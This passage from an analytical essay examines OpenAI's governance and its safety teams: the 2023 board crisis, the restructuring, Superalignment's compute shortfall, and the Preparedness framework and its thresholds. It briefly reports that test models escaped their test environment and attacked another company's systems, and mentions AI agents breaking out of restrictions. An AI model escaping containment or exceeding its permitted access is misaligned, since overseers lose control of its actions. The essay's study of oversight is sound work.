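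The argument also depends on the staff having wanted something at odds with the mission, which is harder to show. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* stresses that employees owned shares. A few months after the crisis, they could sell at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so a $1 million stake would have grown to about $2.8 million. During the crisis, investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares, and some considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. Employees would have noticed the threat to their shares, but they had also lost a popular leader without any explanation, and they might have revolted even if they had owned nothing.

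In 2017, employees' power to leave had protected the mission. OpenAI's leaders dropped the "countries plan" when several employees talked about quitting over it. Page Hedley, who worked there at the time, told Farrow and Marantz that the risk of losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers. Many early recruits had taken large pay cuts to join a nonprofit, while the staff of 2023 had shares to lose. This supports the view that equity changed which side employees were on, although the people had changed as well.

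The remaining premise is that a sensible board would give in. I think this is the strongest part of the argument.

If the staff had left, the directors would have kept legal control of a company with almost no employees, while the same people did the same research at Microsoft with no nonprofit overseeing them. Even a director who cared only about safety had good reason to back down.

The argument explains why a board may be unable to remove a chief executive whom the staff want to keep, but not why it couldn't reserve chips for a safety team or delay one model by a month, since hardly anyone would resign over either.

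### The case that the board bungled it

Other observers blame the directors. INSEAD Knowledge describes a board with limited experience that had lost three members, seemed unable to replace them, and had too few people who understood Microsoft well enough to manage that relationship. IMD, a Swiss business school, called the result an own goal, because a board that apparently wanted to slow AI development had left its opponents in charge. Jesse Fried, whose paper with Idan Reiter predicts this kind of backfire, makes a similar point in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

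Within two days the board lost the support of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer it had made interim chief executive, and within three it lost that of Ilya Sutskever, who had started the process that led to Altman's firing. The board had seventy pages of evidence, and Murati shared some of its doubts, but employees saw none of the evidence and heard only one vague phrase. If Murati had told them in 2023 what she told the court in 2026, some might not have signed the letter calling for Altman's return. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that the directors were too far from daily work to sense how employees and Microsoft would react.

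Better preparation could have reduced the number of employees willing to leave, though it would not have changed who owned the servers or the shares. A well-prepared board might have negotiated Altman's departure, or at least won a real inquiry. It would still have needed the support of most of the staff, which the charter did not give it, so legal control was not enough on either reading.

### The 2025 restructuring

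OpenAI next planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in late 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional company. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI dropped this first plan in May 2025, after what the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. They did more to preserve nonprofit control than OpenAI's own leaders did, although Tallarita had expected little from attorneys general.

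The restructuring closed that October. The nonprofit holds 26 percent of the shares, but it kept the power to appoint every director through a special class of stock. Gioino confuses the two when he writes that the nonprofit gave up 74 percent of its control. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation must also approve any change to the company's stated mission, and it must give the state 21 days' notice before consenting.

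The most important conditions concern safety. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the balancing that Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Altman was one of the committee's four leaders when OpenAI's board formed it in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Its chair is now Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, who may attend the company's board meetings but may not join the board.

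The many directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in keeping the two roles' duties separate, which the company's own compliance officer helps provide. California gave the Foundation a year to add one more director who served only the nonprofit, and in September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's early work on human feedback. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, counts two nonprofit-only directors out of eleven and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

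OpenAI's mission statement also changed. In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, released in November 2025, gives only the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, thinks it will now be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. Fried thinks the loss of "safely" doesn't matter much, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety and the Foundation keeps a veto. He is probably right about the law, as long as the agreement lasts, but he also expects OpenAI to ask for changes if the structure hinders a stock market listing. The removal of the phrase about financial return drew less attention, though it matches what happened to OpenAI more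 closely.

### What nonprofit control did for safety programs

The November 2023 firing is evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit once tried to impose its values on the business. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen nonetheless told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever done so. Whether the nonprofit saved or paid for safety programs depends on the period.

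Before 2019 the nonprofit was the whole organisation, so it paid for Amodei's safety team. Once the for-profit company existed, the nonprofit's spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to Associated Press figures that Claw Times repeats. From then on, safety researchers depended on the company's budget. Altman, rather than the board, proposed the Superalignment team in 2023. No public account from 2019 to 2025 describes the nonprofit's directors funding a safety team, rescuing one or enforcing a promise made to one.

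The safety committee could have changed this, because it has the final say on releases such as GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI has not announced any model that the committee stopped, and as of September 2026 Kolter had not commented publicly on incidents in which the company's AI agents broke out of their restrictions. This is weak evidence that the committee has not acted, because it can delay a release or demand a fix in private. Christiano, who now sits on the committee, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

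In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's chairman announced that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience" (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). The resilience program is meant to help society cope with AI's dangers, and it covers model safety, biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Its head, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but he did not give model safety's share. He also wrote that the early OpenAI team had thought solving alignment was the main task, and that he and his colleagues now see it as "only one part of the puzzle".

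That is a large sum by the standards of independent safety research. For comparison, OpenAI itself gave $7.5 million in February 2026 to an alignment fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Business Today (2026). But $1 billion is small next to the Foundation's wealth. At OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 26 percent stake would be worth about $220 billion, so $1 billion is less than half of one percent of that, although the Foundation can't easily sell shares in an unlisted company. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* also shows that the model safety program was still looking for its founding grantmaker.

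These grants are for work outside OpenAI. They could continue to fund independent researchers if the company closed a safety team, and might one day pay for the work of some of the team's former members. They do not give anyone inside OpenAI a budget, computing power or a say over a release. The Foundation could secure these through the directors it appoints, but it has not publicly done so for any team.

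## OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI publicly promised a share of its compute to its Superalignment safety team. The team lasted ten months. Former members have since described the team's budget in unusual detail.

### The launch

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Leike said most of the existing alignment team had joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

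Training from human feedback works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, and OpenAI expected models to become too capable for people to judge. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then run that system on "vast amounts of compute" to do much of the remaining work. To build it, the team had to find ways to train models on tasks that people can't easily judge, check the resulting model for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity, and deliberately train misbehaving models to see whether the checks caught them. With few chips, the team could do little beyond preliminary experiments.

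OpenAI's announcement stated the compute pledge twice, in different words. Just after introducing the team, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to "this effort", which suggests that the team would get all of that compute. Further down, it promised the same 20 percent "over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, called the team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many teams to contribute. This wording could allow other teams to use some of the compute. Neither version seems to cover ordinary product safety, because OpenAI described its work on making models like ChatGPT safer as separate.

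The promise of compute was also useful to the business. Altman had talked about endowing a prize before he proposed an in-house team in spring 2023, according to Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation, which thezvi quotes. The investigation describes the promised compute as potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told Farrow and Marantz, "It was a pretty effective retention tool." Because a promise can keep researchers from leaving before it is fulfilled, the launch is weak evidence of how much OpenAI's leaders meant to spend.

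### What the team published

The team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), in December 2023. People supervising a superhuman model would be less capable than the model they were training. Nobody can run that experiment yet, so the team used a small AI model in place of the people and tested how much a larger model could learn from it.

The team trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. They then trained one copy of a large model on those flawed labels and a second copy on correct labels, to see how well the large model could do. They measured how much of the gap between the small model's score and the second copy's score the first copy closed. If the small model scored 60 percent, the first copy 75 and the second copy 90, the first copy would have closed half the gap.

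When GPT-4 was trained on language tasks using labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, it closed about half the gap between that model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It did better than its teacher because it already knew much about the tasks from earlier training, so the labels only had to bring that knowledge out. When Burns and colleagues also rewarded GPT-4 for confident answers, including ones that contradicted its teacher, it closed nearly 80 percent of the gap.

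The method worked poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how OpenAI trains ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues also warned that the experiment may overstate how well the method would work on future models. Future models may be very good at imitating human errors, whereas today's large models may not be good at imitating a small model's errors. The large models' training data also included a great deal of human writing, and so already contained examples of the level of performance that the experiment tried to draw out of them, but there may be no such examples of superhuman performance.

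Alongside the paper, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* lists awards of $100,000 to $2 million. The $10 million was about one percent of what the promised compute might have been worth.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) after the team had closed, and credited the work to the "superalignment scalable oversight team". They paid contractors to slip subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to point them out. For code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred CriticGPT's criticism over a human reviewer's in 63 percent of cases. The model sometimes invented bugs, but human reviewers working with it did so less often. It also found hundreds of errors in parts of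 ChatGPT's training data that human raters had called flawless.

The other result was in interpretability. In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI broke GPT-4's internal activity down into 16 million patterns, many of which a person could recognise as a concept. The description was far from complete, since GPT-4 running on these patterns alone performed like a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI did not credit this work to Superalignment, but Willison, in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, noted that Sutskever and Leike were among the paper's nine authors.

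This is respectable output for ten months, but it doesn't show that the team had the compute it needed. Researchers can run weak-to-strong experiments with any pair of models, and fine-tuning CriticGPT took less compute than fine-tuning ChatGPT. One former insider told Fortune that a shortage of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

### How much compute the team received

That interview comes from *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation by Fortune's AI editor. Kahn spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never had close to the promised 20 percent. OpenAI gave the team far less in its quarterly compute budget. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president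 of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati helped make the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn.

In 2026, Farrow and Marantz reported that four people who worked on the team or closely with it put its actual share at between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money. The company disputes that, but in the denial thezvi quotes, it does not dispute the 1 to 2 percent figure.

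Kahn's six sources and the New Yorker's four may overlap, so there may be fewer than ten witnesses in all. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Two former employees have said much the same under their own names. Leike wrote when he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers quit after struggling to get the resources they needed. No one has publicly claimed that the team received its 20 percent.

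OpenAI said the pledge had covered more than the team. In July 2024, five senators asked whether the company would honour it and, if not, what share of its compute went to safety (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). Altman then wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024). "Safety efforts" could include making ChatGPT safer, which the original announcement had treated as separate work. Altman also left out the pledge's limit to compute "secured to date", which made the promise sound larger than it was.

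### What 20 percent could have meant

According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023 and that its total doubled every year after that. Both figures are invented. The team's allotment, with its share of the company's total in brackets, would then be:

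| Year | Company's total | 20 units a year | 5 units a year | Most in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 2 (1%) |
| 3 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| 4 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 15 (1.9%) |
| All four | 1,500 | 80 (5.3%) | 20 (1.3%) | 20 (1.3%) |

With 20 units a year, the team would start with a fifth of the company's compute and finish with a fortieth. With 5 a year, it would start with a twentieth and finish with less than one percent. OpenAI would keep its pledge in both cases, but the team's share would fall by seven eighths, and share is what matters if Gan is right about how safety progress works. The pledge covered only compute "secured to date," so it did not promise the team 300 units, a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would have over the four years.

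A team that received 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute in the first year would have had 1 to 2 units. That is well short of 20 and also short of 5, so it fits only a schedule that left most of the compute until the end. If OpenAI's total kept doubling, the same share over all four years would have come to 15 to 30 units. OpenAI could then have roughly delivered the 20-unit version of its promise without ever giving the team more than 2 percent. If the total had stayed at 100 units, that share would have come to only 4 to 8 units over the four years.

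On the loosest reading of the pledge, OpenAI still has until July 2027 to keep it. But Murati's reported reply to Leike suggests that neither of them read it that way, because 1 or 2 percent would have been realistic.

### Sutskever's lost influence

Sutskever was the team's sponsor, and OpenAI had announced that he had made the team's problem his core research focus. He then voted to fire Altman, lost the power struggle that followed, and never came back to work, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Some reports said he led the team remotely in the meantime, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to its work and no part in directing it. They thought he had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute.

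Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after the November crisis. Leike wrote in May 2024 that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the past few months. The power explanation predicts this timing, since the chief executive and the nonprofit's legal control were the same before and after the crisis.

Another of Kahn's sources said that the shortage had troubled the team from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, since the team may have started with too little and then received even less. The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent is undated, so it doesn't show when the shortage began. Budgets were quarterly, so the team can have gone through only one or two rounds while Sutskever still had influence, which is little evidence of how much his support helped. If the team was already far below 20 percent that autumn, his defeat worsened the shortage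 but did not cause it.

### Altman's view of the risk

Altman's public statements about risk became much milder over the years. In 2015 he warned that superhuman AI might wipe out humanity. In a later interview quoted by The New Atlantis, he said people should be happy "we are a little bit scared of this". But when OpenAI launched Superalignment, it warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade.

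By June 2025, Sam Altman was writing that "the takeoff has started" and that "we'll all get better stuff". He still called alignment unsolved, but compared the problem to the algorithms that keep people scrolling on Instagram. That October, he told Conversations with Tyler that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). Tech Brew reports that he told the New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, but that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

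The change in tone came too late to explain what happened to the team. The clearest examples of the milder tone date from 2025 and 2026, a year or more after the team closed. In 2023 the company was talking about extinction while refusing the team's requests for chips. A private change of mind may have come earlier, but it would be circular to infer it from the refusals and then use it to explain them. thezvi suggests that Altman stressed the dangers when that helped him and played them down when it didn't. If so, his statements are a poor guide to his beliefs at any date.

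The leaders' beliefs about how to do safety work fit the timing better. When Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman replied that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models already in development and less theory about future ones. Leaders with that view could take the danger seriously and still see little use for a separate team working on systems that did not exist yet. But Altman and Brockman said this only after the team's leaders had resigned, so it may be a justification rather than the original reason.

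Some outsiders thought that the team, not the management, had misjudged the danger. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that people who gather around an "impending Great Evil" become more extreme until their organisation marginalises them. On this view, OpenAI's leaders saw that superintelligence was far off and cut the team for that reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* reports that John Schulman, the co-founder OpenAI chose to replace Leike, also expected AGI soon, which is a good reason to doubt this explanation.

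### Competition from products

Leike blamed the company's priorities, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about core priorities for quite some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI had released GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, that same week. Saunders also accused the company of repeatedly putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing.

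These accounts support the crowding-out explanation, though they don't show whether the chips the team was denied went to serving ChatGPT's customers or training the next model. Gan's figures for one leading lab suggest that training was a major competing use. But ChatGPT was already a great success when the team began, so crowding out explains why the team might have been short of compute from its first month, while the power struggle explains only why the shortage got worse.

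Payoff explains less about why OpenAI finished these projects. CriticGPT could improve the data behind ChatGPT, so the company had a business reason to finish it. But OpenAI also published the interpretability work, which had no obvious commercial use, and the researchers had probably done most of both projects by May.

Most likely, products and new models kept the team short of chips throughout, and after November it had nobody left who could appeal its allocations. The evidence for this comes mainly from people who lost the argument. OpenAI could weaken this account by publishing the team's quarterly chip allocations, but has not.

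### Folding the team into research

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 by Kahn's count, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. NE Herald's *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models* (2024) reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it was integrating them more deeply into its research to help meet its safety goals. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024), citing Wired, reports that Schulman took charge of research on the risks of more powerful models.

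Several AI safety experts outside the company defended the move, telling The Information that separating Superalignment from the rest of research may have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can set one group against the other. Researchers who work alongside the people building the next model can see its problems early and don't have to plead for access to it. Working close to a product can also help. CriticGPT's creators, for example, worked with real ChatGPT data and the contractors who rated it.

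The argument is weaker for work on systems that don't exist yet. A team training the next model has a release date, so a colleague studying models several generations ahead will find it hard to get chips from that project. The Information also noted that the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. OpenAI evidently didn't reject separate teams on principle, because that September it created one for its mission, which it later disbanded, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

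OpenAI therefore absorbed the Superalignment team, keeping its staff but ending its mandate, including the four-year goal, and its claim to compute of its own. The team never had any publicly known power to delay a release.

### Who left and who stayed

By August 2024, nearly half of the people at OpenAI working on the long-term safety of AGI had left, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there until he quit in April. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of some 30 remained. Those 30 came from several teams, so his figures can't be compared with Kahn's 25.

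Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman names eight who left. Three of them, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had worked on the weak-to-strong paper, and at least five of its twelve authors had left within nine months of its publication. The others were Todor Markov, Steven Bills, Jonathan Uesato, Yuri Burda and Schulman, who left within three months of OpenAI putting him in charge of the work in May. Lawfare reported that Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on governance with Kokotajlo, had also quit.

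Kokotajlo described people "sort of individually giving up" rather than an organised walkout. He suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it, but he could not speak for them all. He had no figure for normal turnover, and some of these researchers would have left anyway, since OpenAI was the best-known company in a booming industry. Even so, losing 14 of 30 researchers within months is a lot for a group working on a subject that OpenAI had called critical to its mission a year earlier.

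Kokotajlo said some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. The CriticGPT paper marks only Leike, among its six authors, as having left OpenAI by mid-2024. When Goldman asked about the departures, a spokesperson said OpenAI was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" but did not give its own count of them.

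## OpenAI's AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness teams

When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, it still had two other groups concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Preparedness tested new models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and AGI Readiness advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were ready for AGI. In September 2024 the company added a small team called Mission Alignment. It has since closed AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also closed Preparedness, but the company denies this.

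### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, had worked at OpenAI for six years, first as a policy researcher and then as head of policy research. On October 23, 2024, he announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. According to Newsio's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness’ resigns* (2024), he thought that staying meant giving up too many other opportunities and that his research would have more effect from outside. He also wanted to be less biased and felt he had done what he set out to do. In his farewell post, he added that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive, although he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write the company's policies.

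His most noticed statement was that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He said whether they were on track to be ready in time was a separate question, and he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute his judgment. OpenAI had offered to support his independent work, and his account was much friendlier than Jan Leike's had been in May. He also wrote that he had already told executives and the board a good deal about what OpenAI needed to do. His post doesn't make clear whether he considered that job finished or thought they weren't listening.

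Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI moved the economic research group under its new chief economist and the rest of the staff to various teams. Some projects went to Mission Alignment. One colleague, who had worked on tests for dangerous abilities and on rules for AI agents, resigned soon afterwards because they saw no place at OpenAI to continue that kind of work.

A power struggle is a poor explanation for this closure, because Brundage was among the first to sign the letter demanding Sam Altman's return in 2023, so his team did not have a sponsor from the losing side. It matters more that OpenAI didn't replace him. In 2021 it had replaced Paul Christiano within weeks, when his work on human feedback was about to become a product. In 2024 the economics group was the part of AGI Readiness that got a new head and stayed together, and its research is easy to use for a company that sells AI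 to employers and explains itself to governments. The payoff explanation predicts this pattern, but one small team is thin evidence, and a group that existed mainly to give Brundage's kind of advice might not have made sense without him.

### Mission Alignment

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on September 25, 2024, the same day Mira Murati resigned. Joshua Achiam, who had researched safety at OpenAI for years, led it. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in the preceding weeks and moved its seven members elsewhere. A spokesperson said that six or seven people had been moved and would do similar work in their new roles, according to Çıtak (2026). Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and left OpenAI in July.

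Published accounts disagree about what the Mission Alignment team did. Platformer reported that OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission, which would make it something like an internal advocate. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted OpenAI describing its purpose as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds like technical research. The name fits both, since a company can try to align its staff with a mission or its models with human values. Some circumstantial evidence favours advocacy, because the team took over projects from a policy group and its leader's next job was to think about the future rather than to run experiments, but this doesn't settle the question.

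The number of safety programs OpenAI has closed depends partly on what the Mission Alignment team did. If it mostly explained the mission, its end is weak evidence of how much the company wants safety research. If it did alignment research, then OpenAI ended a research mandate for the second time in two years while keeping the researchers. Some journalists have counted it as a closed safety team and others haven't. In either case OpenAI absorbed the team, and Achiam's new title suggests that he hadn't fallen out of favour.

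### Preparedness and its thresholds

Unlike the other two teams, Preparedness had a written procedure that could hold back a model. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, set up the team in 2023, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. That December, a month after the board crisis, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which gave the team its duties.

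The Preparedness team rated each model low, medium, high or critical on four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; and the ability to act on its own. It rated each model twice, once with the safeguards removed and the model adapted to be as dangerous as possible, and once with the safeguards in place. In both cases, testers tried to elicit the most dangerous behavior they could. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below on all four dangers, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

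A model that could break into well-protected software without human help would be rated high for cyberattack risk before safeguards. OpenAI could release it if safeguards, such as training it to refuse such requests or limiting access to trusted users, lowered the rating to medium. If the rating stayed high, the company could keep developing the model but not release it. At a critical rating, the company also had to stop development, except for work that made the model safer.

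The Preparedness team could not stop a model itself. It sent a monthly report to the company's leaders, the board and a Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leaders appointed. In an emergency, it could ask the group for an urgent review. The group made a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he had chosen decided. He could also decide without the group, and the board could reverse him. The team could only give evidence to people who could act on it, but that was more authority than Superalignment ever publicly had.

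Fortune's sources said that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024.

In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry, who led Preparedness, to a different research job. If the power explanation were right, his team should have shrunk within months, but in February 2025 OpenAI (2025) still described Preparedness as the team that identified, forecast and measured catastrophic risks. AGI Readiness lost its leader, Brundage, three months after Mądry's move and closed at once. Altman's general view of risk and nonprofit control were the same for both teams, so neither can explain why only AGI Readiness closed. The most obvious difference between the teams is that OpenAI had publicly promised not to release a model without the tests that Preparedness ran. Also, Brundage chose to leave, while OpenAI chose to move Mądry, presumably with a plan for his team.

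### The 2025 rewrite

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board's Safety and Security Committee, but it doesn't mention a Preparedness team. It also drops the monthly report to the board. The committee gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, whereas the 2023 version promised the board documents without a request. The Preparedness team thus lost its formal role in the procedure more than a year before anyone reported its end.

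*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because it did not think persuasion met its definition of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research and put less emphasis on safety drills. It allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them, provided it said so publicly, judged that this added little risk and stayed stricter than the rival. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argued that the new version was not much of a commitment, partly because OpenAI hadn't worked out what to do about a model that reached the critical level.

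In one respect the new version was stricter. Under the 2023 wording, one way for a model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". The 2025 wording required this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model could reach the critical level more easily. If one did so before OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, the company would "halt further development".

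### The July 2026 reorganisation

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under its research leadership. In a memo obtained by Wired's Zeff, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, told staff that week that he was leaving. His work had included the preparedness tests, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Zeff reported that the resignation followed the reorganisation but did not give Heidecke's reasons. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, replaced Heidecke in the interim, reporting to Glaese.

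Chen's stated reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which he wrote created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wrote this a month before the press asked about Preparedness, so it is better evidence of motive than anything OpenAI said in August, though a manager writing to staff also wants to persuade them.

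Achiam also left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), as did the former safety-team leader Sandhini Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar, who had been head of ethics for less than a year.

Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked another company's systems. A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

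OpenAI disputed this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said on August 18, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget corrected its article, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and apologized. Engadget understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, no longer headed the team. He stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

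The Next Web pointed out that nobody disputes the arrangement itself, in which separate people are responsible for separate dangers, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. The two accounts differ mostly over whether to call that arrangement a team. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the restructuring as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. His defence makes it harder to believe that only one manager changed, since such a change would not need it.

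### How much of Preparedness survived

OpenAI as a company still has the preparedness mandate. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and Europe, and said it would keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where that goes further than the law. The team's own mandate is much weaker, since the team has no role in the written procedure and, if OpenAI's description is complete, no head of its own.

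Most of the staff seem to have stayed. The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job, so the losses were among the managers above the team.

The team's compute is not public, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an estimate for one kind of safety work. It estimates that monitoring the company's most capable models takes about 20 percent as much compute as those models use while being monitored. The Superalignment pledge was also 20 percent, but it set aside compute for research, whereas monitoring adds to the compute needed for work that OpenAI wants to do anyway.

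Authority is easier to test, because a model reached the critical level within days of the reported break-up. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities in an unreleased model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical level and judged its new safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

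The 2023 framework included a similar hypothetical case, in which Preparedness forecasts that a model will become critical in cybersecurity and asks for an urgent review, and the chief executive agrees to hold back training until safeguards are in place. In 2026 OpenAI did hold back training, though it has not said who made the decision. The procedure still worked after the team had lost its leader and its formal role, which is good evidence that the function outlived the team in its old form.

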